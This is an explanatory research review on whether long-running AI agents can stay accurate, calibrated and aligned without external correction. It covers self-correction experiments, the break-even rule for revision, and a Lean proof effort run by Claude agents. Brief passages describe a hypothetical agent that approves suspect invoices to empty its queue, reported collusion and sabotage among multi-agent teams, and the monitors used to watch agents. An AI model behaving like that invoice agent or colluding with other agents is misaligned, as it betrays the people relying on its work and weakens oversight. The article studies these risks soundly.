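# Can long-running AI agents stay calibrated and aligned without external correction?

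## What it means for an agent to run without external correction

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task through a series of actions. It might search a folder of files, write some code, run it, read the error message and try again. Early language models answered a question and stopped, but agents now work for hours, and teams of agents for days, often with nobody reading each step. Anyone who relies on that work needs the results to be right, the agent's confidence in them to be justified, and the agent to still be doing the job it started with. Whether an agent can meet these needs over a long run without external correction is an open question. There is a simple argument that it cannot, and most of the research on the subject bears on a step in that argument.

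### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. The model's weights and its context determine each piece. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training. The context is all the text the model can see at that moment, including its instructions, the user's request, the files it has opened, and what it has written so far. The weights don't change while the agent works, so it can learn during a task only through the text in its context.

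Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. This definition comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer context and writes its next command. A long run may repeat this cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The full sequence of observations, actions and outputs is the agent's trajectory.

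Contexts have a limited size, so on a long job the scaffold has to drop or summarise older text. Many agents therefore keep a memory outside the context, in notes, files or a database, which the agent writes to and later reads back. A note affects the agent's next output only once it is back in the context, where it has much the same influence as any other text, whether or not it is correct.

### How long agents work

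The usual measure of task length is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. They timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and looked for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For each agent, METR fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to that agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which the curve crosses one half, that is, where $b \log t = a$. In March 2025 it stood at about 50 minutes for the best models. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. That November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities relevant to AI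 research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Their update, by the account in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and found some abilities still improving exponentially. The original chart had shown the horizon doubling every four months.

The hours in these figures are hours of human work, so they measure how difficult a task is rather than how long the agent ran. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 16-hour task in a little over three hours. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only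 to someone who remembers what has already failed. In this kind of work, an early mistake can also do damage later.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those timings could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. A tenfold increase in horizon also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, which makes going from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The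 commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate real research horizons at an 80% success rate more than thirtyfold.

The more important limit for the question of correction is that most of the tasks have success criteria that a program can check. The agents also have tools, so an agent that writes faulty code can run it and see it fail. Results are weaker on tasks without such checks. Newsroom America also reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's horizons therefore describe agents that can get feedback from their tools, not agents left entirely to themselves.

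### What counts as an external signal

An external signal is information about right and wrong that comes from outside the model. The table lists such signals for an agent fixing a bug, ordered by their distance from the model whose work they correct.

| Source of correction | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent rereads its own fix and approves it | Any error the model does not recognise as one |
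| A second copy of the same model | A fresh copy reviews the fix without the first agent's context | Errors that come from the weights both copies share |
| A different model | Another developer's model reviews the fix | Errors common to both models' training |
| A tool or test | The test suite runs on the new code | Whatever the tests do not cover |
| A real-world outcome | The program runs for a month and crashes, or doesn't | Harm that is rare, slow or hard to trace to the fix |
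| A human | An engineer reads the fix and asks whether this was the bug that mattered | What the engineer lacks the time or skill to see |

A source of correction that is more distant from the agent isn't always better. A test suite can check code more strictly than a tired engineer can, but only the engineer can object that the task itself was a bad idea.

The second copy is hard to classify. It has the same weights, so strictly speaking it is not an external signal. But it can catch a slip because its context doesn't include the first copy's half-finished reasoning. It will not help much with a mistake that the weights make likely in any context. Adding more copies may even make things worse. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents, and warns that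 quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound when many interact.

### A proof with almost no human input and a strict checker

An agent can work without humans and still receive external signals. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days rewriting a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reported in September that the result had 13 million lines and 29,500 theorems. A researcher occasionally named a priority, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, humans wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

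*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes a rerun that also had no researcher directing the agents. A thousand agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, at a seventh of its original length. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the approach, and 47 lemmas from the first run.

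The agents had external correction in both runs. Lean checked each proof, and nothing counted as proved until Lean accepted it, however confident an agent was in its own argument. The success of the Fermat agents is therefore poor evidence about how agents behave when they have only their own judgement to go on.

Lean could check only whether a proof supported its statement, not whether the statement was worth proving, and when a statement was false it could only keep rejecting attempts. In the 11-day run the agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, so they usually checked one another's before anyone started on a proof. Two entries from the last day of the log show how uneven this checking was. In the first, an agent cancelled a map on the wrong side of an equation, noticed the mistake within the same passage of reasoning, and redid the calculation. About two and a half hours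 later, an agent found the same kind of mistake in a lemma it had already passed as a reviewer, but only because another agent running the same model had objected. Claude chose most of the log's excerpts, so they show that it sometimes catches such errors unaided and sometimes needs a second copy, but not how often.

Checkers can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof a few lines long that Lean accepted. One of Lean's text-handling functions gave different results depending on how the computer evaluated it, which produced a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The bogus proof required an extra axiom, which Lean lists on request, while Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, wrote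 in his blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026) that he had compiled Anthropic's code himself, run an independent comparison tool on it, and found that the proof checks out.

The agents also needed outside help with memory. Early attempts at the 11-day run failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The work succeeded after Anthropic moved it to a platform that kept a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depended on. Such a record can keep a long run coherent even if it contains no assessment of the agents' reasoning.

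### Accurate, calibrated, aligned

An agent is more accurate the more often its answers are right. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are correct. It is aligned if its behaviour serves the goal it was given and the values it started with.

Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 invoices into valid and suspect, and gets 950 right. If it attaches 99% confidence to every verdict, it is fairly accurate but badly calibrated, since its confidence implies 10 errors and it made 50. If it reports 95% confidence instead, it is calibrated but no more accurate. Now suppose its instructions tell it to send suspect invoices to an accountant, but it starts approving them because that empties the queue sooner. It is no longer aligned, even though its verdicts are as accurate and well calibrated as before.

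The Fermat agents came close to a real case of accuracy without calibration. Their finished proofs were correct, but their forecasts were often far off. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and the agents proved it that night. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, though its proof depended on a result that the project expected to take months. These were estimates of time, not probabilities, so they are only a loose test of calibration. Still, Lean corrected the proofs but not the forecasts. An external signal improves what it measures but may not improve the rest of an agent's judgement. A proof checker also can't stop an agent from proving its theorem by doing something it should not, so in the rerun a classifier checked every command before it ran and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

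### The argument that an agent left alone must drift

The case against unsupervised agents has four steps:

1. A model cannot reliably catch its own errors.
2. Its outputs feed back into its context, its memory or its training.
3. Uncorrected errors therefore accumulate.
4. So an agent left alone for long enough drifts in what it believes or in what it values.

An agent's errors can feed back into its behavior through its context or through its weights. An error in the context affects the next step, and its influence ends when the text leaves the context, unless a false note saved to memory returns in a later run. None of this changes the weights. An error reaches the weights when someone trains the model, or its successor, on the model's output. This takes longer, but the effect is more lasting because the error becomes part of how the model responds in general. Model collapse, the loss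 of variety and accuracy over generations of such training, happens through the weights. Evidence about one route may not apply to the other.

A model can catch its own errors on a given kind of task if its review, with no outside hint, removes more errors than it introduces. Experiments have often found this kind of self-correction unreliable. That finding need not hold for every task, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. For example, multiplying factors together to check them is much easier than factoring a large number.

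Feedback through the context is almost automatic, because the model reads its own earlier text at every step. A scaffold can weaken it by starting each subtask with a fresh context, or by carrying forward only results that have passed a test. Feedback through the weights happens only if someone decides to train the model on its outputs.

Errors accumulate only if they arrive faster than they disappear, and even a weak capacity for repair limits their number. An agent that makes one error every ten steps and never repairs any will have 100 after 1,000 steps. If each outstanding error instead has a 5% chance per step of being fixed or ceasing to matter, the number settles at about two, however long the run. This limit rises or vanishes if errors make further errors more likely. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt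 to mistakes, which is some indirect evidence that repair matters in practice. Failures on long tasks also don't look like a steady build-up of random errors. When METR ran GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, several times on each task of roughly two hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Random errors alone would have produced more mixed results on each task. Many of the failures seem to occur because the model cannot do particular tasks, however short the run.

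The last step, from accumulated errors to drift, holds only if the errors tend in the same direction. A hundred wrong file names and misread dates make an agent less useful without changing what it is trying to do, and scattered mistakes may partly cancel. The step would also fail if the original instructions, still in the context, kept bringing the agent's behaviour back in line. It would matter little in practice if "long enough" turned out to be longer than any run people have a use for.

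## Whether a model can correct its own reasoning

The argument that an agent left alone must drift starts from the claim that a model cannot reliably catch its own errors. Researchers usually test this claim by having a model answer a question, asking it to review its answer and try again, and comparing accuracy before and after. This is called intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information about whether its answer is correct. On many reasoning questions, it has improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it, but on some tasks it removes most of the errors.

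### The negative result of 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They prompted the model three times: to answer a question, to review its answer for problems, and to answer again using the review. One question was how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost 5 dollars. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly answered 75 dollars. When prompted to find problems, it wrote that it had made a mistake, and it replaced the right answer with a wrong one. In another example, its first answer of 18 dollars was wrong because it had adjusted twice for guests who would miss a party. It found this error in its review and corrected the answer to 24 dollars.

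Earlier papers had reported large gains from prompts like these. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains only with oracle labels. They compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped as soon as the model got it right. Without the labels, accuracy fell. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

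| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4's first drop on GSM8K amounts to eight questions. But the changes were consistently in the same direction, and none of the three review prompts tried on Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy above the first answer's.

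Oracle labels prevent the model from changing a right answer, and on a multiple-choice question they also rule out each wrong option it picks. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing at random among the remaining ones would fix half of the wrong answers within two rounds. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached with oracle labels.

Huang and colleagues found other flaws in the earlier positive results. In one method, several copies of a model debate their answers. Three copies debating for two rounds produced nine responses and reached 83.0% on GSM8K, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. In another paper, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, and self-correction reportedly raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt had not made clear that the text must include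 all the words. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction to it, the first attempt used 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

### What a fair test requires

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues turned objections of this kind into conditions for a fair test. The procedure must not use the correct answers. The first answer must be the best the model can give with the same information and an equally careful prompt. Any claim that self-correction beats other methods must rest on a comparison with strong alternatives that also use extra computation, such as majority voting. By these standards, they found no study in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks. The weak point was the feedback, since models could usually repair an answer if they had reliable information about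 what was wrong with it.

Studies from 2026 show that these conditions still matter. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 openly available models. One of the largest gains from revision was in Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. But the same model got about 82% on its first attempt at GSM8K problems in CorrectBench, a benchmark for comparing self-correction methods (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*). So revision probably recovered some of the accuracy lost to a poor initial setup.

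Accuracy can also rise after a revision because of formatting. A program usually extracts the final answer from the model's text, and it marks the answer wrong if the model runs out of space or doesn't follow the requested format. Revising gives the model another chance to produce a readable answer. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated this effect from the effect of replacing one readable answer with another. They found that such replacements had almost no net effect on most tasks in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In five small tests of two much larger models, accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points, but none of the rise came from such replacements.

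### The break-even rule

Whether revision pays depends on three numbers. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and $d$ the damage rate (the share of right answers that it makes wrong). After revision, the right answers consist of those that survived and those that the model repaired:

$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)r$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the change in accuracy, $(1-a)r - ad$. Revision therefore helps only if

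$$(1-a)r > ad, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{r}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the model improves if it repairs wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 95%, the recovery rate has to be more than 19 times the damage rate, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. When Zhang gave Llama 3.1 70B 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, it repaired 122 of its 349 wrong answers, or 35%, and spoiled only 159 of its 2,921 right ones, or 5.4%, but its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points. Oracle labels look so good because they hold the damage rate $d$ at zero, so accuracy cannot fall.

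An agent may review its work many times. If the rates stayed fixed, accuracy in each round would follow from the round before:

$$a_{t+1} = r + (1-r-d)\,a_t$$

Accuracy stops changing when $a_{t+1} = a_t$, which happens at

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+d}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance from $a^*$ by $1-r-d$, so if $r+d$ is below 1, accuracy moves steadily towards $a^*$ from wherever it starts. This makes $a^*$ the break-even accuracy, below which revision helps a model and above which it hurts.

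Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result in different symbols and tested it on eight models over five rounds. They measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the remaining rounds, and the predictions closely matched the measurements. Artificially changing the initial accuracy did not change the final accuracy. They call $a^*$ an upper bound, which is right for a model that starts below it, but GPT-4's decline in the 2023 experiment looks like an approach to $a^*$ from above. GPT-4 lost 4 points and then 2.5, and if each later loss were also 62.5% of the one before, its accuracy would settle near 85%. This estimate is very rough because the experiment used only 200 questions.

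In practice the recovery and damage rates change between rounds, partly because the mix of questions changes. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. In each round it has a 60% chance of repairing any one of 50 of them, and it can never repair the other 50. The first round repairs about 30, so the recovery rate is 30%. Of the 70 that remain, only 20 are repairable, so the second round repairs about 12 and the rate drops to 17%. The damage rate can fall too, because the right answers that survive tend to be the more stable ones. The input can also change, since an agent often has its earlier answers and critiques in its context, whereas Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer. A single measurement of $r/(r+d)$ is therefore more useful for predicting whether the next revision will raise or lower accuracy than for predicting accuracy after a hundred revisions.

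### Tasks on which revision works

The most detailed evidence that intrinsic self-correction can work comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on four kinds of task. The models had to solve 234 SAT puzzles by finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. They also answered about 500 open-answer and 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks; answered 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge; and played 840 rounds of the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

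On SAT and the word games, the model received its answer again and either kept or revised it. On BBEH and HLE, it wrote a separate critique first. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which revision turned a wrong answer right, followed by the percentage on which it turned a right answer wrong.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.75 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
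| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.75 / 13.25 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.25 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.75 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

Gemini Pro refers to Gemini 3 Pro on SAT and BBEH and to Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE, because the Gemini 3 Pro preview became unavailable partway through the study. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 combinations, though several gains are small enough to be due to chance.

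DeepSeek V3.1 on SAT is the case where the rule most favours revision. The model solved 184 of the 234 puzzles (78.6%) at the first attempt. Revision fixed 34 of the 50 failures and broke one correct answer, so the recovery rate $r$ was 68% and the damage rate $d$ was about 0.5%. To break even, $r$ had to be 3.7 times $d$, and it was about 125 times $d$. Accuracy rose to 92.7%, and would settle at 99% if both rates stayed the same over further rounds.

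Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 140 of 400 multiple-choice BBEH questions correctly, or 35.0%. Revision corrected 51 of the 260 wrong answers and spoiled 53 of the 140 right ones, so accuracy fell only to 34.5% even though the outcome changed on 104 questions. The recovery rate $r$ was 20% and the damage rate $d$ was 38%. Their ratio was 0.52, just below the 0.54 needed to break even at this initial accuracy.

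The HLE results show that accuracy can rise without much correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it lost 17 of its 22 right answers. Its second answer was right 23% of the time when the first had been right and 12% of the time when the first had been wrong, which is not far from answering the question afresh. A fresh attempt does little harm when there are so few right answers to lose, but losing right answers at the same rate would ruin work that was mostly correct. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, the same model also changed its clue on 98.7% of turns when the prompt asked it to reconsider, and its score fell.

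### Why easily checked tasks differ

A SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true", and a solution must satisfy every clause. Finding a solution can require a long search through combinations, but checking one only requires going through the list. If the answer is right, the model finds that every clause is true and has no reason to change anything, which keeps the damage rate low. If the answer is wrong, the model finds a clause that fails and can start the repair there. Kamoi and colleagues had already noted that tasks like this are exceptions. Another of their examples is a request to name politicians born in New York, where the model can check the names one at a time.

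To test whether this explains results beyond SAT, Stav and colleagues asked two language models to rate 23 kinds of BBEH task by how easy their answers are to verify. They compared the ratings with the average gain from self-correction and found a correlation of 0.65, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. The amount of reasoning a task requires also correlated with the gain, at 0.54, while initial accuracy hardly did. Revision lowered scores by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, which rank near the bottom on both ratings. It raised them by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. Zebra puzzles had only a middling verifiability rating, so ease of checking does not fully explain the gains. The correlation also differed widely between models. It was 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro.

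The study did not give the models the correct answers, as a fair test requires. But the SAT review prompt explained how to check each clause and the first prompt did not, so some of the gain may come from better instructions. The researchers also did not compare revision with majority voting or another use of the same amount of computation. Neither weakness explains why revision spoiled very few right answers on SAT, since fresh attempts alone would probably have spoiled more.

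A model can therefore catch its own errors in some kinds of work but not in others. An agent has a good chance of finding its own mistake in a timetable, because it can test the result against stated conditions. It has much less to check against when judging whether a source is trustworthy or a plan is wise. Even on checkable work, it may miss errors in its own output that it would fix in someone else's, a tendency called the self-correction blind spot. The generation-verification gap, which is the benefit of a model's own judgement, also matters when a model trains on its own verdicts.

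### More elaborate methods

Tie and colleagues compared eleven correction methods on seven sets of questions, and the results varied widely. Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer, raised average accuracy on harder maths problems from 75.1% to 81.8%. Reflexion, in which a model writes down lessons from failed attempts, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points without outside tools and raised it by 3.4 points with them. The largest gain among methods that need no extra training came from Self-Refine, which raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. That starting point is suspiciously low, because GPQA questions usually have four options and blind guessing would score 25%.

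They also measured the two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using chain-of-verification, an intrinsic method in which the model writes and answers questions that check its draft. Claude corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. Tie and colleagues consider this a good result, but by the break-even rule, these rates improve accuracy only if it starts below about 84%. Claude's own first answers were right 88.3% of the time on HotpotQA, a test of factual questions, and 81.3% on AQUA, a maths test. At the rates measured on each test, revision would have added less than half a percentage point to either score. On GPQA, where Claude started at 32.3%, it would have added about 19 points. These estimates are approximate because the answers Claude revised came from several models.

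Reasoning models gained little from an extra round of correction in CorrectBench, perhaps because they already revise while they think. Those revisions can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter R1 model answered a competition problem correctly with a small thinking budget and incorrectly with a larger one. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly abandoned the right answer. In one case, it counted 220 arrangements, raised the possibility that it had overcounted, and changed the number to 198. All 80 cases are harmful changes, so they don't show how often longer thinking repaired an answer.

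Revising solutions before a majority vote can also improve accuracy. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models write eight solutions, revise each in four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and then take a vote. A small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, reached 58.0% on a standard maths test, against 29.4% for a plain vote over eight solutions. But the method used 104 generation passes, 13 for each solution, while the plain vote used eight. Without the criticism step, the model still reached 55.6%, which suggests that most of the gain came from rewriting the solutions and little from finding errors in them.

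Revision corrects some of a model's answers and spoils others, so Zhang trained small classifiers to decide which answers to revise, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when the classifier chose which to revise. On a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised another model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. The classifiers also learn from examples with known answers, so an agent that uses one relies on an external signal from before the run.

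### Small models with the answer in hand

A model might fail to correct itself only because it doesn't know that its answer is wrong. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) removed that obstacle for models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each question a model got wrong, they gave the model the correct answer and its own faulty reasoning, and asked it to write a hint that would lead to the solution without giving it away. The model then tried the question again with its hint.

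Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the procedure left right answers alone and so had a damage rate of zero. Many hints were too general or contradicted themselves. Longer hints did worse, often repeating fragments of reasoning or drifting into unrelated statements. Reasoning models gained no more than ordinary ones. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot explain its mistake when given the answer is unlikely to find the mistake without it. That is plausible, although writing a useful hint is a somewhat different skill from noticing an error, and the result may not carry over to larger models.

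### Settling on an answer

Models' answers often stabilise under repeated revision. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that ask a model to make its answer less toxic or less biased. The prompts set a general aim without identifying what is wrong with the particular answer, so this is still intrinsic self-correction. Most of the tests used Zephyr 7B, a small open model, and repeated the instruction for five or ten rounds. Performance improved and then levelled off, on average within six rounds, and usually after the first on multiple-choice questions. Outputs also varied less from round to round, and calibration error fell.

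Liu and colleagues treat this convergence as a strength, and it does count against the idea that every further round of self-review must make a long-running agent worse. But the instruction determined whether the model settled at a more or less toxic level. With immoral instructions, their measure of toxicity, taken from the model's internal activations, settled at a more toxic level than with no correction. When they inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise moral run, the measure jumped towards toxicity immediately, regardless of progress in earlier rounds.

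The break-even rule leads to the same conclusion for reasoning. Accuracy settles at $r/(r+d)$. At the rates measured above, that would be 99% for DeepSeek V3.1 on SAT and 34% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice BBEH questions. Someone who saw only that accuracy had stopped changing could not tell whether it had settled at a high or low level.

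## Why models miss errors in their own output

A model may miss an error in its own work because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because it has the knowledge and does not use it. For example, an agent that has learned a tax rule wrongly will misapply it and then approve the result at every review. An agent that writes 3 + 4 = 6 may also miss the mistake, even though it would probably object if someone else had written it. The first agent needs outside information, but a different prompt or better training might be enough for the second. The claim that a model cannot catch its own errors therefore depends on how common each case is.

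Models hold knowledge that they fail to use. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gekhman and colleagues on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found that ranking possible answers to a factual question by the model's activations can put the right answer first, even while the model keeps giving a wrong one.

### The same error in two places

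To separate the two explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question. The wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. If a model fixes the error in the user's message but not in its own turn, missing knowledge cannot be the reason. The size of this effect is the self-correction blind spot:

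$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Each $P$ is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. A blind spot of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of the time these models reached the right answer. The last column is for errors in the model's turn with the word "Wait" added after them.

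| Planted error | In the user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to 286 trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| Errors in 1,313 GSM8K solutions | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Errors from 448 model-written solutions to harder maths problems | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. On the GSM8K errors, it reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own turn, a blind spot of 32.8%. Its blind spot was larger on the trivial questions, at 57.2%. One likely reason is that the planted text there is already a complete answer, so a model that stops writing has missed the error, whereas a user's message always calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of whose turn the error is in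 from the effect of where it comes in the conversation.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found a related effect in ten models, including GPT-5. The models tended to rate the same work more favourably when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. When they rated their own code in a fresh context, 99% of the time they scored a patch that passed its tests above one that failed. When they gave the rating in the same response as the patch, this fell to 89%. Telling a model that it had written the work made little difference, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably help.

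### Bringing unused knowledge out

Adding "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could have fixed most of the planted errors. But every item in the benchmark contained an error, so the experiment did not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. An agent would run that risk if it added the word to everything it wrote, and to add it only to its mistakes, it would already have to know where they were.

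Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Most of the examples that teach models to answer questions don't show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. In five datasets of this kind, the median example contained no correction markers (words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hold on"), and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median numbers of markers were 30 and 170.

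To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 worked examples that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about maths, yet the model got better at fixing maths errors, which suggests that it had learned a general habit rather than new facts. But part of the fall comes from the formula, because the blind spot also shrinks when the model fixes fewer errors in the user's message. On the GSM8K errors, the model's success rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for errors in its own turn and dropped from 65.2% to 55.6% for errors in the user's message.

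Changing the activations directly also worked. The average difference between activations when the error is in the user's turn and when it is in the model's own turn gives a direction that represents whose turn the error is in. Shifting Llama's activations along this direction, towards the user's side, increased its recovery rate on GSM8K errors in its own turn from 1.9% to up to 31.4%. A shift of the same size in a random direction increased it only to 2.8%. "Wait" hardly moves the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

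### Errors the models made themselves

All these figures come from planted errors, most of which the models could fix when a user presented them. A model's natural errors are likely to be harder for it to fix, because it tends to make them where its knowledge is weak. Tsui therefore took errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and not corrected, and showed each error to the model that made it, this time in a user message. The models caught about 74 of the 988 errors, with rates from 4.3% to 10.8% depending on the model and the test. For one of the two sources of errors, leaving out the hardest competition problems raised the share only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

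The 64.5% measures how much worse models do when an error they can often fix is in their own turn, whereas the 4.3% to 10.8% is the share of all surviving errors that a model could fix once the errors seemed to be someone else's. Unused knowledge has therefore been shown to explain 4.3% to 10.8% of the surviving errors in these small models.

Missing knowledge may not explain the rest. A model that misses an error in a user's message may lack the knowledge to catch it, or it may have failed to use that knowledge there too. Tsui therefore calls these cases ambiguous and treats the measured share as a lower bound. Even that share may include some luck, because a model also counts as having caught the error if it solves the problem afresh and happens to get it right.

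This result should lower expectations for a popular remedy. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a model review its work in a fresh session, so that it sees its own output as outside input. If the fresh session only moved the error into the user's message, it would have corrected few of the small models' natural errors.

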